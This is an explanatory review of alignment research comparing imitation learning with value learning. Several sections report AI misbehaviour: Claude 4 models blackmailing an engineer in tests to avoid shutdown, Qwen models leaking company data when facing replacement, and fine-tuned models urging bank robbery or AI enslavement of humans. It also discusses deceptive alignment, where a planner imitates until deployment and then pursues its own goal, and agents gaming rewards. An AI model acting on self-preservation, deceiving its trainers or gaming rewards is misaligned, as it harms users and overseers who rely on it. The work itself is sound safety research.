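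Byrnes (2026) gives the reasons in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A network might be trained to imitate a game-playing program as that program learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The program improves because an algorithm changes its weights at every step. The imitator's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce the effect of a million changes using only its temporary internal activity. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would find the learning algorithm and run it, but a real network can represent only what fits in its fixed structure. Byrnes accepts that networks can imitate a few steps of learning in this way. He thinks a language model can imitate "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of introductory category theory, but not the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would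 extend to Joe spending years building a new field.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that writing notes would not let the model learn as a person does. In it, a model that has never encountered linear algebra, or anything derived from it, receives the textbooks in its context window. To understand eigenvectors it must first understand matrices, and it has to work all this out again from the text, in a fixed number of steps, every time it produces a word. Any notes it writes are more text to work through in the same way. A student would need months with the same books, but they would gradually become easier for her to read as her brain changed.

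A commenter thought a model might learn to write explanations suited to itself, each making the next easier to absorb, and that this could work even if it was messy and inefficient. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at it. Others pointed to new methods, such as Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026), which converts a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as continual learning, by which he means building new knowledge on earlier new knowledge indefinitely. Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment, so his argument about the limits of a particular kind of network is plausible but untested. It also becomes hard to test if he can always attribute a model's success to the enormous amount it has already read.

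If designers add a separate method of learning, Byrnes argues, they lose the reason for trusting the copy. He imagines a program that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If it then improves by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind. The claim that the machine does only what the person would do was true of the imitation, but it doesn't cover what the machine has since learned by maximising its score.

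One suggestion is to keep training the machine on good character as it learns, or to have it check each change against the values it already has, as people often do. Byrnes replies that if a fixed judge does the checking, a powerful learner will find ways to fool it, and that if the corrections are gentle, years of other learning will outweigh them. Nobody has described that other learning in enough detail to tell whether it would.

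Wyeth wants to avoid the addition. He would have the machine learn only by imitation, but imitate *how the person learns*, so that it changes as she would. This requires searching a broad family of learning algorithms, including something close to a human's, for the one that best matches her behaviour. Byrnes agrees that such a search could work in principle, but points out that each candidate takes a lot of computation to run, so researchers normally use such searches to adjust only a handful of settings. He thinks that to build something that learns like a person, they would have to work out how the brain does it, which he would call reverse engineering. Wyeth sees no reason in principle why imitation couldn't produce such a learner, and he has recently come to favour betting that fairly minor changes to current methods will be enough for continual learning.

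### Whether this is still imitation

If the copy of the doctor handles the new drug as she would, it has applied her values in a situation where nobody had observed her, which is what value learning was supposed to do. Such a copy has learned her values implicitly, much as Shah expected of a good enough clone.

The training method still matters. The argument for trusting an imitation applies to a copy trained only to match the agent, including how she learns, but not to one that picked up its newer habits by being trained to raise a score.

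The doctor's values might also be inseparable from her copy. Wyeth suspects that a person's values are about as complex as her mind, so the only way to evaluate them is to run the mind. If so, a hospital that wanted to know how much the doctor would pay for one more recovery would have to ask her copy, though it might get a considered answer within seconds.

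## Which errors are more dangerous

Any machine that copies a person or infers her values will get something slightly wrong. A copy makes its mistakes as they come up. A machine that maximises a learned reward function searches its options for the highest score, which may well belong to an option the function has overrated.

### How an optimiser finds the mistakes

Suppose a taxi has 1,000 possible routes to the hospital. One takes 12 minutes and 998 take 30. The last goes through a flooded underpass, which for the driver is as bad as a trip of 500 minutes. She always takes the 12-minute route. A copy of her does so on 99% of trips and otherwise picks one of the other routes at random. It enters the underpass about once in 100,000 trips, and its mistakes cost on average

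0.01 × (998 × 18 + 1 × 488) / 999 ≈ 0.18 minutes per trip

Another machine plans with a learned reward function that is right about 999 of 1,000 routes but scores the underpass as if it took 5 minutes. The machine therefore takes the underpass every time and loses 488 minutes on each trip.

Underrating a route does much less damage. If the function had scored the best route as terrible, the machine would have taken a 30-minute route and lost 18 minutes.

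A more thorough search makes overrating more dangerous. If each route independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being badly overrated, a machine that considers ten routes has about a 0.1% chance of coming across such an error. The chance rises to about 63% with 10,000 routes and nearly 100% with 100,000. So the same reward function can be harmless in a weak planner but dangerous in a strong one.

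*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a reward can lead to very bad outcomes even if it only rarely differs from what the designers want. It cites a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximising a function of only some of the things a person cares about can be arbitrarily bad for her. If no feature recorded the primary school, a copy of the taxi driver might drive past it now and then, while an optimiser would do so whenever that saved a second.

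A copy's mistakes can be serious too, since a random error may cause a crash and one mistake can lead to more. Other people may also find a copy's weaknesses and exploit them, as the toll-road owner does by paying to be listed first. But the copy itself doesn't search for its weaknesses, which is a considerable advantage.

### Means mistaken for ends

If a student does a boring task only to reach a goal, a learner that concludes she enjoys the task has treated a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much harm this kind of error can do.

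This might seem fairly harmless, because the machine would at least be pursuing things that the person pursues. Marklund and colleagues show that it can lead to the worst possible behaviour, using an environment with three states. It can be pictured as a clinic:

- In the *common state*, the doctor is waiting for a patient. This is worth 0 per hour, and if she is willing to see one, a patient arrives with probability ε each hour.
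- In the *instrumental state*, she gives the patient an unpleasant blood test, worth −1. She can then repeat the test or go on to the treatment.
- In the *terminal state*, she cures the patient, which is worth M. She then goes back to waiting.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best policy is to test each patient once and then cure them, which earns an average reward of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 0.97 per hour. Suppose a machine has learned every reward correctly except the one for the blood test, which it scores at +5.

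| Policy | True reward per hour | Learned reward per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Test once, then cure | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Repeat the test for ever | −1 | 5 |

The machine keeps drawing blood from its first patient forever, and no policy has a lower true reward. It avoids curing the patient because it would then earn nothing during a long wait. Scoring the test at +1, a hundredth of the value of a cure, would be enough to cause this.

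The general result uses the *value* V of a state, which is the reward that an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, compared with its long-run average. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is the true reward. However small β is, the theorem says that if M is large enough and ε small enough, a machine that maximises r̂ will stay in the instrumental state. In the clinic, anything above about 2% is enough.

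Learning from people's choices can produce far more conflation than that. In a common method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that she prefers the one with more reward. But people also think about what will happen after the clip ends. If the doctor has to choose between starting a blood test and leaving the patient in the waiting room, she picks the test because it helps her cure the patient. Marklund and colleagues prove that when both clips show a single step from the same state, and the person takes later rewards into account, the learned reward function is V plus a constant, even with unlimited data. In this case β is 1, and the machine would score the test about 97 points above waiting. With longer clips, the machine learns a mixture of reward and value.

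This matters for narrow value learning in Christiano's sense, because most of the subgoals it tries to learn are means. A machine that pursued one of them without limit could end up like the machine in the clinic. A reflective demonstrator may make this error more likely, because she does more things to bring about distant results.

The theorem about choices doesn't cover IRL in general. A learner that uses the Boltzmann-rational planner takes future reward into account, so it can explain the blood test as a step towards the cure. But a learner that assumes the doctor looks only one step ahead can explain the test only by supposing that she likes testing.

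Potential shaping doesn't cause this harm, because the agent loses the bonus for reaching a state when it leaves that state. The conflated reward adds the bonus every hour and never subtracts it.

A slightly inaccurate copy of the doctor would do much better. If it mistakenly repeated the test 1% of the time, it would give about one unnecessary blood test per hundred patients.

To finish a level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there instead of fetching the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to value the one-minute exercise for its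 own sake might repeat it indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and the researchers expect that real learned rewards will rarely fit their definition exactly. They expect trouble in cases such as curing a patient or passing an exam, where the valuable states are hard to revisit and the useful but unrewarding ones are easy. Enjoying a view of the river doesn't fit this pattern.

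One remedy is to model people's choices better. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a method that learns r and V together from the same choices, so that V can account for what people do for the sake of later rewards. This should help, but the method would have to separate the two very accurately, since a few per cent of conflation was enough in the clinic. Van Roy also suggests that the machine keep learning about the reward as it acts and ask before it takes a large risk.

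### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced machine trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, whereas an advanced imitation learner is likely to imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain step by step how the training would fail.

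The historical half of this argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history doesn't show what people would do if they could. Thousands of fast copies working together might be able to take control. The claim that very few people would accept extinction doesn't depend on the historical evidence and seems right, but it is also a guess about people in a position no one has been in.

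Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction. A copy of Bob that buys cigarettes every week is safe in this sense, and so might be a copy of a tyrant who wants a large population to rule. Even if the conclusion is right, a copy may not serve anyone's values particularly well.

They answer six objections. Two of them bear most directly on what a slightly wrong copy might be like.

### Planning without human limits

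In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argued that because people's decisions come partly from planning, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should acquire something like a planner, but probably not exactly the human one. For example, a person may plan only a limited way ahead, while the learner's planner may have no such limit. Such a planner could have dangerous subgoals of its own, like gaining resources. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. He noted that mistakes in imitating a person might be relatively harmless, and that designers could try to restrict the learner to models that don't plan in this way.

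Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so a learner might adopt it wherever the person happened to act well. They reply that the learner has to account for all of the data, which is full of evidence of people's limits. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper behaves nothing like an agent that would first take over the world to make sure the paper was good.

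Suppose a learner prefers simple models, and so starts out 99% sure that a taxi driver is an unlimited planner and 1% sure that she is an ordinary one. She keeps going home at six while there are still fares to be had. If the probability of this each evening is 0.9 under the ordinary model and 0.1 under the unlimited one, ten evenings multiply the odds in favour of the ordinary model by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so the initial preference for simplicity hardly matters.

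Cohen and Hutter add that a model that treats her as human in most contexts and as a perfect planner in a few would be oddly cumbersome. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to find the right model if it is only a small change away.

A critic can answer that a neural network doesn't compare complete hypotheses like this. It may first learn to plan in general, and only later learn the shortcuts and restrictions that make planning human. Until then, it would contain a planner without human limits. This is possible, but such a network would still predict people badly, so its designers would have reason to keep training it. The main danger is that someone uses it before that training is finished.

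The arithmetic also works only where the two models make different predictions. The driver's evenings distinguish them, but none of her recorded trips shows what she would do with a billion dollars and nobody watching. There, the copy would have to generalise from her smaller choices. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strongest when Coverage holds.

### An imitator that only plays along

The other objection is that the machine might imitate well for the wrong reason. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they called *deceptive alignment*. Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning and that it argued only that deceptive alignment could happen. In Cohen and Hutter's version for imitation learning, two different networks could match the recordings equally well.

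- One network works out what the person would do and outputs that.
- The other contains a planner with a goal of its own. The planner believes that it is part of a program on a computer on Earth, that training will change it unless it imitates well, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. It imitates the person until the machine is in use, and then pursues its goal.

Since the networks behave identically during training, their scores don't show which one the designers have.

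Cohen and Hutter doubt that a planner inside an imitator would acquire those beliefs. The planner exists only because it helps with the present prediction, perhaps by deciding which calculations to run. That requires beliefs about how its choices affect the calculation in progress. It has never seen them affect anything else, so a belief that its choices will matter next month makes it more complicated without making it more accurate. Physics also doesn't determine whether the planner should regard a later version of the network, with different parameters, as itself.

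An obvious answer is that a language model's training data includes a great deal about how engineers train and use language models, so the relevant facts are available to it. In reply to a related objection, Cohen and Hutter say that a planner has to predict the results of actions it doesn't take as well as those it does. A description of the Earth, including the computer that runs the planner, doesn't specify how to connect those possible actions to the rest of the world, so the planner needs extra machinery to do that. This is a fair point, but it is hard to say how much extra machinery a network would need if it already understood computers and planning.

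They also doubt that the planner could protect itself. During training, its only useful job is to approve the output of the part of the network that imitates the person, and "a rock could do that". After each example, training adjusts the network's parameters, including the planner's. The planner can only approve or refuse the imitation, and neither choice is likely to cancel so many adjustments at once. Over time, training should put the planner's parameters to better use and replace the planner with a fixed "yes".

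Cohen and Hutter expect the planner to fade more gradually if it shares its parameters with the imitating part. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and slowly gets worse at music.

One could reply that training mostly adjusts the parameters that affect the output, and a planner that always approves may affect the output too little for training to change it much. Cohen and Hutter accept that this part of their case isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built. They give good reasons to think deception is unlikely in a pure imitator, but they don't prove that it can't occur.

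Learning values wouldn't avoid the problem, because a network trained to maximise a learned reward over months could also contain a planner with its own goal. Beliefs about the lasting effects of its actions would be useful to it from the start. Cohen and Hutter regard long-term planning agents of this sort as the real danger, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators.

### Maximising a reward while staying near a copy

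A designer who wants more than a copy can offer, but doesn't trust the learned reward function, can combine the two. The machine maximises the reward and pays a penalty for departing from the copied policy:

maximise E[ reward under π ] − λ · KL( π ‖ copy )

KL( π ‖ copy ) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / copy(a) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and infinite if π ever does something the copy never does. If the copy takes an action once in a thousand times and π always takes it, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. λ sets the weight given to the divergence.

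For a single choice, the best policy under this objective multiplies the copy's probability for each action by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. The learned reward function rates the flooded underpass 7 minutes better than the best route, and the copy enters it about once in 100,000 trips. The new policy enters it on about 1.1% of trips with λ = 1 and about 92% with λ = 0.5. The penalty can limit the harm from a bad reward function, but only if λ is high enough, and a high λ also limits real improvements.

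Cohen and colleagues say that the leading language models of the time were trained in roughly this way, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a model that only predicts text. They call the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do". Their main result is that this principle becomes unreliable when the copy is a Bayesian predictor of the trusted person and the optimiser is capable.

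Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetrical. Training keeps KL(person ‖ copy) small, so the copy gives a fair probability to whatever the person does, but it can still give some probability to things she would never do. If the driver never enters the underpass and the copy enters it once in 100,000 trips, a policy identical to the copy has zero divergence from the copy and infinite divergence from the driver.

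A careful Bayesian can't avoid giving some probability to such possibilities, because in a new situation it doesn't know enough to rule them out. The proof shows this for an idealised predictor that considers every computable model and halves a model's prior probability for each extra bit in its program. For any model that fits the driver's behaviour so far, there is another with an added instruction to maximise the reward from the first time it snows in June. Until then, the two make the same predictions, so the recordings don't change their relative probability. If the instruction takes 20 bits (a realistic one would be longer), the new model keeps about a millionth of the old one's probability.

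An optimiser can therefore wait for snow in June and then maximise the reward, with a total divergence of at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats. This limit stays the same however long the optimiser continues, so the average divergence over a million actions is tiny. The limit holds even if the driver would never behave this way.

More recordings help very little. They capture some simple events that had never happened before, but others remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as recordings accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

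To see whether anything like this happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. A version of the language model Mixtral trained only to predict text played the student, and it was also the copy the agent had to stay close to. The agent received more reward when a second program rated the student's replies as more positive. Instead of penalizing divergence from the copy, the researchers limited it to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

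With 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Further silence added little, because a language model that has seen several empty turns assigns a high probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the unmodified teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

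With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always behave in a way that the copy would in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to the copy but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people the copy had learned from. Empty turns were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small average divergence per word is not very reassuring.

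This is suggestive evidence from a few runs, with three agents on the larger budget and four on the smaller. The researchers discarded one of those four because it had learned too little. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that the best policies for a reward are usually simple. It does show an optimiser turning a copy towards a simple behaviour that the people it copies would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues think this helps explain an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues (2023). In that study, a policy was optimised for one reward and scored on a similar one that stood in for the true reward. As the policy moved further from its base model, that score followed a roughly quadratic curve that eventually turned downwards.

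Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy they call "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It keeps the penalty but replaces the copy with the conservative imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it, and asks the driver when it is unsure. If the true model of the driver is among the leading models, a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of her. If even one leading model gives zero probability to her entering the underpass, so does the imitator, and no reward is high enough to send the taxi in.

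The machine still has to ask her at times, and it gives up whatever a more unusual but better policy could have achieved. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to efficiently compute such an imitator, or even approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might have failed to learn the same thing about her.

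## What trained models show

Developers of language models use both copying and something closer to value learning, so their models provide some evidence about what a copy learns. A language model first learns to predict text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and training minimises the same sum L(π) as behavioural cloning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the cloning with different demonstrators, using a smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developer wants.

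Developers usually add reinforcement learning. In one common version, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score well. A reward model is closer to a person's values than a cloned policy is, because it can rate an answer that no demonstrator would have thought of. But it learns only what people approve of in the comparisons they saw, and a language model trained too hard to maximise the score will produce answers that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

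In 2016 Christiano did not expect imitation to become dangerous as it was scaled up. He thought it might stop working, and that developers would then replace it or add to it. Developers of language models have mostly added to it.

### Whom a language model copies

The demonstrators in the first stage are all the people whose writing ended up in the training data. Some of them thought for years about what they wrote, but much of the web is quick posts, advertisements and quarrels, and nothing in the data marks which passages were carefully considered. The data also include fiction, and even if a novelist is very reflective, a model that learns to continue her novel must also predict what a poisoner in the story does next. Whom the trained model imitates therefore depends largely on the text so far, and it is not a copy of any particular person.

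In the fine-tuning experiments described below, other language models wrote most of the example conversations, often following a document about how an assistant should behave. The people who reflected on how it should behave were mainly those who wrote the document, and they didn't demonstrate the behaviour themselves.

This mixture of demonstrators matters when a model meets a situation that its fine-tuning did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 models, made by the AI company Anthropic, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in the tests the model worked alone and could send emails. The researchers think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. As evidence,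 they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one of these tests when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

Unlike the copy of the taxi driver, which had no recordings to guide it at the entrance to the new tunnel, a language model in an unfamiliar situation has plenty of recorded human behaviour to fall back on, though that behaviour may come from the wrong people.

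### Bad car advice and bank robbery

Shah guessed that a good enough clone would have to learn a person's aims. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

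*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the broad change did not appear in controls where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the conversation presented it as educational. The effect of insecure code therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each kind they generated 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on these datasets and then tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. All the wrong-advice datasets caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting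 when asked for quick ways to make money.

A calculation shows why a copier might generalise like this. Suppose the first stage of training leaves the model 97% confident that the assistant is an honest expert, 2% that he is careless about code but otherwise decent, and 1% that he is malicious. The expert writes insecure code 5% of the time, and the other two write it 90% of the time. After ten insecure answers, the expert is practically ruled out, and the careless programmer is twice as likely as the malicious one. Another 6,000 insecure answers will not change that ratio, because both characters are equally likely to write them. The model should then act maliciously about a third of the time. But if a student asks for insecure code to study, the expert is as likely as the others to write it, so the model remains 97% confident that the assistant is an honest expert.

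Neural networks don't literally compare characters like this, but the calculation illustrates the same problem as the doctor who always prescribed drug A. The behaviour fits several motives, and which one the learner infers depends on its prior. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also found that the damage varied considerably from question to question.

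Wang and colleagues looked for characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, which researchers can often interpret. Of 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 that became most active after training on wrong answers, and then the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. One of these represented what they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity made them behave better. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for wrong answers wrote in their reasoning that they had a "bad boy" persona.

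Those reasoning models had learned through reinforcement learning, with no bad answers to copy. A grader gave them more reward for wrong answers than for right ones. A single number per answer carries much less information than a complete example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Switching from demonstrations to rewards therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from generalising a narrow lesson.

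*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of the sampled questions. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.42%. In an aligned model, adding one component that normally responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" raised the rate to 62%. Components picked at random from those that changed most had almost no effect.

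To find out where these characters come from, the researchers searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated the components, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did. The researchers conclude that the answer format, or something about model-written phrasing, must matter. A plausible reason is that both kinds of text teach a model how villains behave, but only the answers also teach it that the assistant is a villain.

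These experiments support Shah's guess up to a point. The copies learned something general enough to govern their answers on subjects they had not trained on, and researchers could find part of it and strengthen or weaken it. It is less clear that it should be called values. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. The insecure code had displaced the assistant's earlier good character just as easily, so neither seems anything like the settled conclusions of a person who has thought for years.

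More realistic training data also had weaker effects. Wang and colleagues found that training on human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become generally malicious, but they deceived people and undermined oversight more often.

### Red crosses and red diamonds

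Reinforcement learning also leaves motives ambiguous, as an experiment with much simpler agents shows. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. An agent that always finds the red cross might be looking for red things or for crosses, and it earns the same reward either way.

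The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then gave copies of them a second stage of training with a new object, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. The set included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

The agents' choices between the objects in these pairs were mostly consistent. The researchers used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs, and were right about 90% of the time. The agents' preferences depended on details that the reward did not determine. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared little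 for diamonds. In general, shape mattered more than colour, a known tendency of the kind of network the researchers used.

Early goals also survived later training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the goal is worth some fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross makes red and crosses worth 5 each. A red diamond is then already worth 5 because it is red, so training on it adds only 2.5 each to red and diamonds. The agent now values red at 7.5, crosses at 5 and diamonds at 2.5. It prefers crosses to diamonds, although its latest training rewarded only diamonds. Training in the opposite order would make it prefer diamonds.

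A fuller version of this model, which could give some features more weight than others, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear cases. A version given only the last stage of training was correct in 77%. A version given all the stages but not their order did almost as well as the fuller version, so the order seems to matter much less than which things an agent once had to pursue.

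The experiment used one kind of network, one training algorithm and a single run for each training history. A maze-solving network is also very different from a language model. But developers train language models in stages too, and a model that learns good conduct last may keep aims it picked up earlier. Like the simulations with the damaged ant, the maze experiment suggests that a reward leads to good transfer only if the learner comes to care about the right features of the reward.

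### Cheese and its reasons

Telling the learner the reason is one way to settle an ambiguity like this. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) with a dataset of conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. Someone could have these preferences because she values affordable things or likes American culture, or purely as a matter of taste.

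The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained one on documents that attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. They then gave both copies the same fine-tuning on the cheese conversations. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents tended to prefer cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each showed its value more strongly than a copy trained only on the documents.

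So learners that copy the same behaviour can act differently in new situations, depending on what they believe about the reasons for it. But nobody recovered a value from behaviour here, because the documents stated it, much as the doctor could have stated how much she would pay for another recovery. The model learned from the examples to act on that value.

Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, self-preservation. They wrote a document for an AI explaining, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They trained models on texts discussing the document, then on short conversations that followed its principles. They tested the models in the role of a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Without the new training, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions such as leaking company data in 68% of tests, and Qwen3-32B did so in 54%. Training on conversations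 that included written reasoning lowered these rates to 48% and 14%. Training on both the texts and the conversations lowered them to 5% and 7%.

These effects are large, but some of the benefit may have come from the documents' extra coverage of self-preservation, the subject of the test, rather than from the reasons they gave. The advantage also shrank as the number of conversations grew. With up to 80,000 conversations, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents, if the conversations included reasoning. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods. On present evidence, documents mainly reduce the number of examples needed, which is very useful where good examples are scarce.

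The team also compared three versions of the document, all with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed sub-rules and was about as long as the explained version. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations worked better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate of this failure from 20% to 2%, and sub-rules cut it to 12%. In Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with sub-rules, but this is weaker evidence because the failure was already rare.

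### Refusing, and explaining why

Kutasov and colleagues made the closest comparison between copying good actions and copying the thinking behind them. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI didn't do so. For a second version of the transcripts, they gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant acted the same way in both versions, but in the second it more often discussed why the action was right.

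Three test scenarios gave the trained models a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

| Training data added | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
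| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got similar results when they cut several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. But the extra instructions may have improved the answers in ways other than adding reasons. A model can learn the wrong lesson from a refusal. In one transcript produced without the instructions, the AI decides against sabotaging a rival system but discusses the decision largely in terms of its own goals. A model that copies this thinking has no reason to refuse when sabotage would serve its goals better.

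The last row of the table is the most relevant to transfer. In those conversations, a person has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the AI has the dilemma and can act. This small dataset matched the much larger one and produced the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had done little to improve behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models did.

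These results are encouraging for copying that includes the agent's explanations. Cloning produced every row of the table, and nobody inferred a reward function. The better datasets recorded more of what a thoughtful agent does, including her explanation. If the taxi driver said "the bridge, because it's quicker" at every station pick-up, a copy of her words and actions could use that reason to choose another route when the bridge closed. But a copy can also learn to recite reasons that don't govern its actions. The reasoning in these transcripts was the explanation the assistant gave openly, and the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.

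A learned stand-in for values did badly in the same experiment. Kutasov and colleagues chose transcripts by their score from Anthropic's reward model instead of by whether the assistant had refused. The resulting model misbehaved more than the one trained on plain refusals. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in that setting. This is only one result with an old reward model, but it shows that learned rewards can fail to transfer for much the same reason as a copied policy. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based reinforcement learning, even though the tools were of no use there, also made the models improve faster on the tests. Part of the original problem may therefore have been that the tests looked unfamiliar.

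### Knowing the principles without acting on them

Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories, written by language models, about admirable AIs. Together these lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was aimed at blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The stories included the characters' reasons as well as their actions.

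This seems to conflict with Vetter and colleagues' finding that stories about villains did not reliably corrupt a model. But Anthropic's texts were written by a model, were often about AI, and came before a stage of chat training. Any of these differences between the experiments could explain why the results differ.

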